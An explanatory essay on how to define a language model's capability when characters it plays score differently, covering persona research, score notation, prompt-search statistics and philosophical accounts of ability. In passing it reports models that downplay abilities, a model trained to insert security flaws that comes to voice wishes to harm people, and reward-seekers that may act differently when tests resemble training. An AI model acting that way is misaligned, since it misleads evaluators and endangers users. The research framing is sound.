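# Defining a language model's capability when its prompted characters perform differently

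## Why one set of weights gives different scores in different roles

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to answer questions in the voice of a helpful assistant. People mostly judge what a model can do by its test scores, which depend in part on the character whose voice the model is producing. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová et al., 2024) gives a small example. The ChatGPT assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, answers a simple arithmetic question correctly and precisely. But when the same question is put to a father in an invented scene, and the prompt specifies that he has no calculator, he behaves as if he cannot arrive at an accurate result, as a real father might.

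The same GPT-4 produced both replies, and only the text before the question differed. The father's transcript alone would suggest that GPT-4 is poor at sums, and the assistant's alone would suggest the opposite. Milička and colleagues, who went on to test the idea on simulated children, conclude that what people call a model's capabilities are those of the persona it simulates, and they think it is a mistake to claim that the model itself lacks an ability. The father example is a single conversation from October 2023, so it illustrates their position but doesn't establish it. Judging that position requires knowing how the same program produces both speakers.

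### From weights to a speaker

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Current models have billions of them. Training sets their values. First, in pre-training, the developer runs the model over a vast body of text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, w₁ … wₙ, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To write, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

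*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks "What is 347 × 28?" and begins a worked solution. To continue it well, a model needs to know how to multiply multi-digit numbers. But people also make arithmetic mistakes, guess, or say they would need a calculator, and a model that predicts text well has to continue those passages too, including the errors.

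A base model, which has had only pre-training, has no consistent voice. If its prompt is the opening of a script in which a helpful assistant talks to a user, the most likely continuation is something such an assistant would write. One early method, which Marks and colleagues describe, placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question for this purpose. Developers now also adjust the weights in post-training, to make the model more likely to give the responses they prefer in dialogues between a user and an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the weights shift toward answers that score well. Once the model is in use, a developer can also add a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and is often hidden from the user. The default assistant is the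 character the model plays when nobody has asked for a different one.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8k, for example, tests mathematics, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions. A score of 80% on a mathematics benchmark means that the text the model produced under the testers' prompt gave the right answer to four items in five. The character speaking in that text was the default assistant, unless the testers chose another.

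### The simulator and its characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes between a simulator and its simulacra, terms taken from a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous writer Janus. The simulator is the base model together with the sampling procedure and the interface. A simulacrum is a character that the simulator produces when it runs. On this view, an answer is a prediction of what a certain kind of speaker would write next, so it depends on the speaker's limits as well as the model's. For example, a man without a calculator would probably be vague about a long multiplication, so a vague reply is the better prediction even if the model could compute the exact product.

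A prompt usually doesn't determine a single speaker, either. Shanahan and colleagues compare the situation to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks for the answer, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. This is because it never chose an object, and the conversation so far is compatible with a range of them. Shanahan and colleagues hold that characters work the same way. If they are right, a prompt that doesn't specify the speaker's competence can produce replies from speakers of varying skill.

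Some errors, though, come from the weights and occur whatever role the model plays. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a helpful and knowledgeable assistant whose model finished training before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. With no access to outside information, the assistant names France, the 2018 winners, as the reigning champions, and a more knowledgeable role would not help. Similarly, Milička and colleagues note that a model such as OpenAI's Ada-002 can imitate a mathematics teacher quite well and still be limited in basic arithmetic. Marks and colleagues draw an analogy with fiction, where a character may state that water boils at 50°C either because the author meant the character to be wrong or because the author doesn't know the correct temperature.

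Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the simulacra it can produce. The defensible reading of "sum" is that the simulator can do whatever any one character can do, since an arithmetic total would double-count what a chemist and a chemistry teacher both know. This is close to true by definition, but it is useful because it means that a single success by one character establishes a minimum for the model's capacity, while the father's failure doesn't establish a maximum. It doesn't follow that one character will combine all the skills, or that anyone knows which prompt would produce the character with a given skill.

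### How post-training settles on one character

Most users only meet the Assistant. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explain this with what they call the persona selection model, an idea they do not claim is original. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Their account is distinctive in treating a training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. For example, a model trained to insert security flaws into code that users have requested also begins to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues reason that a person who inserts such flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training has made the Assistant more like that person.

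The account applies to skill as well as values. A base model has learned from both good and bad code. It can write good code but often writes bad code, because bad code is often the more likely continuation. On this view, post-training mainly elicits abilities the model already has. Marks and colleagues describe the view as common among developers but do not treat it as settled, and they cite one result for it and one against. Models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, which suggests that post-training adds little that is new. However, small models trained further on hard chess puzzles appear to acquire a skill from scratch.

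Newer evidence favours the part about personas. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories with two rival types of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones, who respond differently to the same trigger. The Assistant picked up most from the characters who resembled it. When a system prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more. A base model trained on the stories showed the same pattern when prompted with an Assistant-like persona.

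Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With another model's help, they wrote a list of 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role, and a language model judge removed the responses that did not express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on its way to the next token, over each role's remaining responses. This gave them one point per role in a high-dimensional space. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of points differs most.

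The leading direction corresponded to similarity to the default assistant. Bards and ghosts lay toward one end and reviewers and consultants toward the other, and the roles' positions were closely correlated across the three models (every pairwise correlation was above 0.92). On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default assistant, which Lu and colleagues had recorded separately, was only 0.03 from one end. On the other leading directions, it was well inside the range. For later experiments, they defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all the fully played roles. This axis was similar to the leading direction.

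Post-training does not seem to create the direction. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same directions when they ran the same responses through the base version of Gemma. When they pushed the activations of two base models toward the Assistant end, the models' self-descriptions shifted toward supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. They write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant's region. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen still gives its name as Qwen, but after a push away from the Assistant end, it gives its name as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI moved the models away from the Assistant without such a push.

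All this supports the idea that the default assistant is one location among many, but we can conclude less from it about scores. The persona directions account for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chats. Other things, probably including the subject under discussion, account for the rest. Lu and colleagues ran benchmarks to check that holding a model near the Assistant did not damage its abilities. They did not set out to test whether a model does worse at mathematics when playing a ghost than when playing a consultant.

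### Whether the assistant is still just a role

Shanahan and colleagues confined their account to base models and warned that after reinforcement learning the distinction between simulator and simulacra "may start to break down". Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning substantially. Marks and colleagues concede that it can build skill with no human example to imitate, as when game-playing programs went from random weights to superhuman chess and Go. The more of an assistant's competence comes from reinforcement learning, the less natural it is to describe its score as that of one character among many.

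Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user is about to toss a coin to decide between an exercise about dice (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). When the model continued the user's own words from the point where the coin lands, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model typically split about evenly across many variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected text in which the Assistant was not the speaker, which would not happen with a neutral simulator. Outside the chat format, however, post-trained models mostly still behave like base models. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, given a bare request for a poem about cats, continued it as though it were a line in a programmer's notebook file. Marks and colleagues add, as an impression only, that their model did not seem to predict any worse during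 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

Others have moved further from the role-play view. The forum post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* considers whether the Assistant is comparable to a character such as John F. Kennedy. Kennedy existed independently of any model, but the Assistant never has, so there may be no difference between the Assistant and the model's conception of it. Another post, *RL creates split personas*, starts from the persona selection model and argues that heavy reinforcement learning (RL) teaches a model to adopt, in each context, the persona most likely to earn reward there, along with that persona's beliefs about the situation. The post describes this as far from proven and offers no new experiments. A competing explanation is that training produces a reward-seeker, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines as a model that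 optimizes for what it believes the grader rewards. On either account, a model could behave differently in a test that looks like a training task than in an ordinary chat, even though people would attribute both behaviours to "the default assistant".

This doubt matters more for the assistant's score than for the father's. If the assistant has become more than a role, its results are stronger evidence about the model than those of a character invented in a prompt. But the father is a role either way, and the weights that produce his wrong sum can also produce a correct one.

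A claim about what a model can do may therefore refer to any of three quantities. Latent competence is what the weights make possible, whether or not anyone has found a prompt that brings it out. Default performance is how well the default assistant does on a stated task under ordinary conditions. The elicited maximum is the best score that testers find when they search a stated set of prompts, characters or methods with a stated budget. The father's answer is only one character's result under one prompt, not any of these quantities. The three probably coincide for GPT-4 on a simple sum, because the default assistant already gets it right. They differ when the default assistant fails and another prompt succeeds, or when the model has the ability but every prompt tried so far has failed.

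## Writing down the three quantities that get called capability

Two of these three quantities are scores, and a little notation is enough to define them. Take a model whose weights, θ, stay fixed, and a task with n items and a rule for marking the answers. Let p stand for a prompt, including any character it sets up. S(p) is the share of the items that the model solves under p. Because the software draws each token at random, the same prompt may succeed on an item in one run and fail in the next. So let qᵢ(p) be the probability that the model solves item i under p. S(p) is then the average of these probabilities:

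S(p) = (q₁(p) + q₂(p) + … + qₙ(p)) / n

The score from a single run is only an estimate of S(p). *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of the same models on the same questions and found that 5.37% of individual results flipped between right and wrong. The rate was zero for one model and almost 11% for another.

Default performance is S(p₀), where p₀ is the default prompt: the task's question, put to the released model without assigning a character. The elicited maximum is the largest S(p) that any prompt in a stated set P achieves:

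E(P) = max S(p), over all p in P

The elicitation gap is E(P) − S(p₀). It can't be negative as long as P includes the default prompt.

These symbols leave out other things that affect a score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the version of the system, whether it is a fine-tuned variant, the interface, the sampling settings, any tools, and the inference budget, meaning the limit on tokens or queries. A difference between S(p) and S(p₀) is an effect of the prompt only if all of these stay the same.

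### Why latent competence is not a score

Latent competence has no formula of this kind, because weights produce no answers without a prompt. Every score is S(p) for some prompt p, and testers have to infer latent competence from these scores.

Defining latent competence as the maximum score over all possible prompts fails because some prompts contain the answers, so any model that can copy would score 100%. Allowing unlimited attempts fails for a similar reason. If a model solves an item with probability q in one attempt, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. As *GuidedSampling* (2025) points out, unlimited samples will eventually include the right answer if the model gives it any probability at all, so a model that gets a sum right once in a million tries would count as able to do it.

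A model's score can also depend on the form of the task, even when the same knowledge is being tested. *EduArt* (2026) tested models on art history questions from school materials. Models that scored above 94% on multiple-choice questions could score below 25% when they had to complete a text, and below 10% when they had to find the errors in one. Which of these scores reflects what a model knows about art history depends on how one defines having a capability.

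Statisticians handle such cases by treating ability as an unobserved variable. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) do this for 21 models in *The Capability Frontier*. They assume that each question has a topic and a difficulty, that each model has an aptitude for each topic, and that these determine the model's chance of success. They look for the values that best explain the models' right and wrong answers. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that their structural choices are ad hoc and can influence the resulting aptitudes.

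An ability can grow while the score falls. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, separates the decision rules that a system's information and tools support from the smaller class that it can carry out within a stated budget. In Liu's example, the task is to decide whether two bits differ. An older system sees only one bit, so it can do no better than chance. A newer one sees both and could in principle answer perfectly, but the only rule it can carry out within the budget is the opposite of the correct one, so it gets every item wrong. Liu's larger class covers a whole deployed system rather than the weights alone, but the same gap can exist between what the weights make possible and what any prompt within the budget brings out.

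### A maximum needs its set and its budget

Adding prompts to P can't lower E(P), because the previous best prompt is still in the set. Suppose one laboratory reports a maximum of 70% after trying ten prompts, and another reports 75% for a different model after trying a thousand. A reader needs to know the set and the budget to tell whether the second model is better or the second laboratory just searched harder.

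The budget matters separately from the set because nobody can test every prompt in a large set. In practice, a program proposes prompts, tries them on sample items, revises the promising ones and stops when its budget runs out. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the score as a function of the budget B, namely the average score on new items of the prompt that a search with budget B returns. In the paper's experiments, B ranged from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. Unlike E(P), this score can fall as B grows, since a longer search may settle on a prompt that happens to suit the sample items but does worse on others.

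### The best single character and the best character for each item

"The best score any character can reach" has at least two meanings. E(P) requires one character to take the whole test. A more generous measure picks the best character separately for each item and averages those characters' chances of success:

R(P) = average over items of max qᵢ(p)

Suppose a test has two items, and a chemist always solves the first and never the second, while a historian does the reverse. Each character scores 50%, so E(P) is 50%, but R(P) is 100%. Researchers in algorithm selection, who try to match each problem to the program that solves it fastest, have long used separate names for these two quantities. *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?*, for instance, compares the "virtual best solver", the best program for each problem, with the single best program overall.

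A third measure is more generous still. It gives every character one attempt at each item and counts the item as solved if any of them succeeds:

U(P) = average over items of 1 − (1 − qᵢ(p₁))(1 − qᵢ(p₂)) … (1 − qᵢ(pₘ))

*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) sets out this distinction for groups of models, and the same algebra applies to the characters of one model. E(P) never exceeds R(P), and R(P) never exceeds U(P). The product in the last formula assumes the attempts are independent. If two characters each solve an item half the time, at least one succeeds 75% of the time when their attempts are independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 100% when they are dependent.

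Anyone who can write the winning prompt can achieve E(P) by using that prompt for every item. Achieving R(P) requires knowing in advance which character suits which item, and that seems to be hard. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods for choosing which model should answer each question, and all of them stayed far below the item-by-item maximum. The methods learned the models' broad strengths but struggled to predict which model would succeed on a given hard question. The study involved choosing among models rather than characters, but the prediction problem is of the same kind. Achieving U(P) takes several attempts and some way to recognise a correct answer, such as tests that a computer program must pass, but no prediction.

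An invented example shows how easily U(P) can mislead. A tester gives a model 100 items and gets these results:

| What the tester ran | Items solved |
|---|---|
| Default assistant, once | 60 |
| Best of three characters, once | 64 |
| Three characters, once each, counting any success | 78 |
| Default assistant, three times, counting any success | 74 |

The characters score 78 and the default assistant scores 60, but the characters had three attempts at each item and the default assistant had one. With three attempts, the default assistant scores 74. So 14 of the 18 extra points come from the extra attempts, and only the other 4 can be due to the characters.

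Running the default assistant three times instead of once can be enough to raise the number of items solved from 60 to 74. Suppose it always solves 50 of the items and has a one-in-five chance of solving each of the other 50. One run then solves 50 + 10 = 60 items on average. Over three runs, the average number of items solved at least once is 50 + 50 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 74.

Even the remaining 4 points are doubtful. If the characters solved 10 items that the default runs missed, and the default runs solved 6 that the characters missed, the difference of 4 has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 4. The points might also come from the single character that scored 64, rather than from variety among the characters. Running that character three times would show whether they do.

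Repetition often produces gains this large in practice. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sent a model the same prompt many times to raise the share of problems it solved at least once. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software tasks, GPT-6-Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. If a tester had assigned a new character for the second attempt, they could easily have credited that character with the six extra tasks.

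*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) compared three models on 500 mathematics problems, taking 30 answers per problem from each model. The best single model solved 96.13%. Choosing the best model for each problem gave 97.40%, and counting a problem as solved if any of the three models succeeded gave about 97.99%. Three attempts by the best model alone did practically as well as one attempt by each of the three. Scores this close to 100% left little room for improvement from using different models, so harder problems might give a different result.

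In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the prompt while keeping the number of attempts equal. They had GPT-4o mini make 100 attempts at each problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. With no addition to the prompt, the model solved 82.1% of the problems at least once. Assigning it roles such as "mentor" or "innovator" raised this to 82.6%, while giving it hints about how to approach the problem raised it to 89.9%. All three figures would have looked like large gains if compared with a single attempt using the default prompt.

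### How chance produces a high maximum

Guessing makes the problem with U(P) much worse. Suppose ten characters know nothing about a subject and guess at random on questions with four options. Each is wrong with probability 0.75, so all ten are wrong with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056, and together they "cover" about 94% of the questions. Every character's true score is still 25%, and so is R(P), because no character is a better choice than another on any question. The control from the earlier example shows the problem, since ten guesses by the default assistant would also cover about 94%.

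R(P) avoids this problem only if testers know the true probabilities, which they have to estimate from a few runs. If they run each character once and credit the best result on each item, they are estimating U(P) instead of R(P). *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes this error for randomised algorithms. The bias grows with the number of randomised algorithms and shrinks as testers average over more runs. Cameron and colleagues propose first finding the algorithm with the best expected result on each problem, then estimating performance by resampling that algorithm's runs.

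The error is still common with language models. Fowler and colleagues found that with ten runs or fewer per question, the simple method inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested a related method, picking the number of sampled answers that worked best for each science problem. This seemed to add 14 points for one small model and 17 for another. Using half the samples to pick the number and the other half to score it reduced those gains by 2.2 and 2.6 points. Most of the gain remained, but achieving it requires already knowing the right answers.

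Chance also inflates the best single score, E(P), when testers compare many prompts on few items. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each is tested independently on 100 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. Under a normal approximation, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best prompt would therefore score about 60 + 1.87 × 4.9, or 69%, and the worst about 51%, a gap of 18 points between equally good prompts. With 1,000 items, the best would score about 63%. Real prompts tend to fail on the same hard items, so their scores move together, which usually reduces the effect.

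Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, derived the exact distribution of the best score among t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets k or fewer items right, then the best of t guessers gets exactly k right with probability F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ. For ten guessers on 100 two-option questions, the expected best score is 57.5%, compared with 50% for one guesser. They then tried up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompts of six small models, on 16 tasks. The best score beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it did not beat the expected best score of as many guessers.

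For prompts that do better than guessing, the chance level has to come from the data. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) compared 36 prompts with an original one on spotting toxic comments, using Gemma 3 12B. They sorted the comments into eight groups by the identity mentioned and scored each prompt by its accuracy on its worst group. They then resampled the test items 4,000 times, each time subtracting each prompt's observed lead over the original from its resampled lead and recording the largest remainder. They used the same resampled items for every prompt, which preserved the overlap in the prompts' errors. Chance alone gave the best of the 36 prompts an average lead of 2.7 points, more than the actual winner's lead of 1.9. On a second task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the winner's lead exceeded the chance level, so such gains are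 sometimes real.

Another problem is that the top prompt can change with the sample of questions. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) scored 20 prompts on repeated random samples from two benchmarks, using three small models. For Mistral 7B on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, five samples of 200 questions produced five different top prompts. The weak prompts stayed near the bottom, and mostly the strong, nearly equal ones changed places. Du and colleagues suggest ranking prompts by their average score minus a penalty for how much it varies between samples. This helped in some of the noisiest cases but slightly lowered accuracy in some others.

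The standard remedy is to choose the best-scoring prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. In the example of 20 equal prompts, the winner's score would fall from 69% to about 60% on the new items. For R(P), testers choose a prompt separately for each item, so they need new runs on the same items rather than new items. For U(P), the remedy is to give the default prompt the same number of attempts.

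Results from Zhang and colleagues show how much held-out items can matter. They used two search programs to tune prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, then scored the shortlisted prompts in several ways on items the search had not used. Reporting the highest score gave figures about 0.7 to 0.9 points above those from choosing the winner on half the items and scoring it on the other half, averaged over ten splits. Zhang and colleagues emphasise larger gaps of 1.0 to 3.1 points, but they measure those against a rule that picks at random from the whole shortlist, with better prompts more likely, so part of the gap is a real difference between the top prompt and the others. A difference of a point or less matters little when the gain is large, but it can make a slight loss look like an improvement.

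Holding out half of 100 items leaves 50 for the final score, which raises its standard error from 4.9 points to 6.9. Repeating the split and averaging the scores, as Zhang and colleagues do, recovers some of the lost precision.

### Averages, maxima and worst cases

One prompt is a poor basis for a claim, and a maximum takes care to measure, so testers can instead report how scores vary over a set of prompts. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, gave this approach its standard form. They collected roughly 200 paraphrases of the instructions for each of 25 tasks, added a smaller set for 14 more, and tested 20 models, producing about 6.5 million scored answers. Tiny changes in wording had large effects that differed between models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction asking for a word without a certain letter raised one Flan-T5 model's score by 46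 points on average and lowered a smaller one's by 28.

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who will use it. A company building one fixed prompt into a product should use the maximum, checked on new items. A developer announcing a new model should report the average, which reflects performance under ordinary variation in wording. For a chatbot whose users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score, the maximum multiplied by 1 − (maximum − average), which penalises a model whose best result is far above its average.

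The choice of quantity can change the conclusion. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first place by maximum, with 0.74, but its average was only 0.17. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. If about 240 paraphrases each had a true accuracy of 17% on 100 items, the best would score roughly 28% by chance, so luck can't explain the maximum of 0.74. The model could do the task far better than its average suggests, but most wordings didn't elicit that performance.

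Later work has used all of these summaries. *TREAT* (2025), a benchmark for models that write code, reports the average over several prompts. It found that scores changed considerably with the prompt, but the vast majority of models kept their rank. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and classification. It compared their published single-prompt scores with the spread over many prompts. Some published scores were near the top of the spread and others near the bottom, so a default prompt may overstate or understate a model's performance.

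*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports the worst, average and best scores. For Llama 3.2 1B trained with a single prompt template, these were 0.47, 0.58 and 0.65. Training on all the templates in mixed order raised them to 0.66, 0.71 and 0.72. The best score rose by 0.07 and the worst by 0.19, so someone who saw only the best scores would miss the larger gain.

The worst case matters most when users choose the wording and a failure would be serious. The lowest of many noisy scores is, on average, below the true minimum, so the worst case needs the same statistical care as the maximum. It can also understate an improvement. Marchenko and Somov take the minimum over groups of items rather than over prompts. They found a prompt that raised accuracy on toxic comments in Amharic, the worst of six languages, by 6.1 points. The worst-language score rose by only 2.4 points because German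 became the new minimum.

None of these summaries shows the effect of repeated attempts. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends reporting the score as a curve over the number of attempts, along with how much results vary between samples. In the invented example, the default assistant's curve would start at 60 for one attempt and reach 74 for three. The 78 from three characters would then be compared with the 74.

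## Deciding what it takes for a model to be able to do something

A score records what happened in a set of runs. Concluding that a model can or can't add requires assumptions beyond that record. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only in combination with assumptions A. Inferring that a model would do about as well on further items of the same kind requires mostly statistical assumptions. The items must be independent draws from one source, there must be enough of them, and the developer must not have trained the model on them. A claim about an ability also requires a view of what it means to have an ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already holds such a view, usually without stating it.

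A model's default assistant might get 98 of 100 two-digit additions right, while the same model gets 40 right when a prompt asks it to play a student who is bad at arithmetic. Most people would say that the model can add. The rival accounts of ability disagree about why it counts as able to add, what the lower score shows, and what to say if nobody had seen the higher one.

### The weights, the character or the whole system

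To get an answer from a language model's weights, someone has to add a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a sampling procedure, which picks each next token. A company that sells access usually adds hidden instructions, input and output filters, and connections to other programs. "The model" could refer to the weights alone or to the weights with some or all of these additions.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a rule for separating a model from its background conditions. It makes sense to count a feature as part of the model if testers hold it fixed in every evaluation, and as a background condition if they vary it. Since testers vary prompts, sampling settings and sometimes even tokenizers, Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture and treat everything else as background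 conditions. They regard this choice as largely a convention, to be judged by its usefulness.

Under this rule a character is normally a condition, because a tester can change it with a sentence. But if a homework app always tells the model to play a fellow pupil, and every test of the app keeps that instruction, then the tests measure the model and the character together. The app may be unable to do long division even though the model can. Outsiders who can only reach a model through a company's website are in a similar position, because they can't change the hidden instructions.

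A system can have less ability than its weights. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that catches every instance of some harmful output. The model and filter together can't produce that output, but the model keeps the general ability and lacks only the ability to use it in that deployment. A system can also have more ability than its weights. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues mention in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that language models at first failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi, but played reasonably well once researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a different model.

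### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished speakers' competence, which is what they know of their language, from their performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains the distinction with everyday errors. A native English speaker may blurt out "I swimmed yesterday" or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses. The speaker knows how to conjugate "swim" and how clauses fit together, but makes these errors because attention and memory are limited. An English speaker who hears Mandarin and understands nothing, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

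Psychologists try to tell these situations apart by removing the obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea what gravity will do, but they also have poor control of their hands. When infants watched puppet shows instead, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, as though surprised. The same method can confirm that an ability is absent. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but that might be only because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the syntax, so Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

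Firestone wrote mainly about programs that classify images, but the distinction carries over to language models. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a base model may be unable to answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format, yet still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible completions. They warn against reading human qualities into a model's output too easily, and against dismissing a capacity because the model doesn't show it in a recognisably human way.

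The student who is bad at arithmetic doesn't fit this picture neatly, because the prompt asks the model to imitate someone who makes mistakes. A wrong sum may be the right output, and a more capable model might produce a more convincing student. A short memory or an awkward answer format, by contrast, interferes with an attempt to answer correctly. An account of ability therefore has to distinguish failed attempts at a correct answer from outputs that weren't attempts at one.

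### Success under some conditions

The simplest way to separate ability from any one performance is to ask whether the model succeeds under some conditions. In Harding and Sharadin's version of this existential account, a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably does X across the relevant questions. They call this the orthodox analysis, after similar accounts of human ability, and suggest that machine learning practitioners mostly use it. In the notation for the elicited maximum, a model can do X if E(P) is high enough for a wide enough set of prompts P.

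As expected, this definition implies that the model can add, because the default assistant scores 98. The student's 40 doesn't change that, because one good set of conditions is enough. The word "reliably" also excludes flukes. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of answering any question correctly, but it would be odd to say it can do arithmetic.

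The conditions under which a model is tested can supply the answer. If a user types, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57, it has only followed an instruction, and the exchange is no evidence that it can add. A defender of the existential account might require the prompt to work reliably, which this one doesn't, since the same instruction gives the wrong answer to 23 + 35. That requirement doesn't solve the problem, because Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any rule for turning a question into an input. A tester could write a rule that works out each sum and inserts it, so that the prompt for 23 + 35 would contain the instruction to output 58. Any program that can copy a number would then count as able to add, as it would under a maximum over all possible prompts.

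Copying is only one way of being right by accident. Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised the labels of these vases, or he may be sorting them by wear, and the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. They cite similar cases in language models. BERT, an early model, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using simple rules such as looking for shared words. Its performance fell on items where those rules give the wrong answer. GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset of causes and effects that researchers were using to test causal reasoning.

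### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin repair the account with an idea that philosophers have used since the early twentieth century. In its simplest form, a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. Their version for models, the conditional analysis, keeps the search for favourable conditions but changes what has to hold in them. A model is able to do X if and only if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds in doing X across the relevant questions when its output is best explained as directed at doing X. They call a model with such output "trying", but don't claim that models have intentions.

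A tester can find out whether an output was an attempt at X by changing the input. If it was, the output should change when the tester alters something relevant to X and stay the same when the tester alters something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked to add 23 and 34. Replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, while rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is not. If the model is adding, it will answer 58 when the number changes and 57 when only the wording does. If it is obeying an instruction to output 57, it will answer 57 both times, so its original answer wasn't an attempt to add. If it is obeying an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60, a correct answer is luck, and rewording the question will probably produce a different number. The tester can also check directly whether the model is obeying the instruction to output 57, by replacing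 57 in the instruction with another number and seeing whether the output changes to match.

An output can be an attempt and still be wrong. A model that adds but sometimes forgets to carry is trying to add, and its errors count against it. Harding and Sharadin build this into a protocol:

1. Choose a way of measuring X and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
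3. Run every question under each set and record the outputs.
4. Discard the outputs that were not attempts at X, using a test chosen in advance.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under some set of conditions, it is able to do X. If there is no such set, it is not.

Discarding outputs changes what a score means. By the ordinary rules of probability, the score under a prompt p breaks down as

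S(p) = t × s + (1 − t) × g

where t is the share of questions on which the model tries, s is its success rate when it tries, and g is its rate of accidental success when it doesn't. Suppose a model tries on 60% of the questions, succeeds on 95% of those, and is right by accident on 5% of the others. Its score is 0.57 + 0.02, or 59%, but the figure that bears on its ability is 95%.

Harding and Sharadin make the same division, though without this formula, when they explain what common techniques do. Worked examples in the prompt help partly by raising t, since they make clear which task the model should do. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raises s. Training a model to refuse harmful requests lowers t and, for most abilities, leaves s unchanged. They advise caution about ability claims when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Even when t is fairly high, the model may be trying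 only on the easy questions, which would inflate s.

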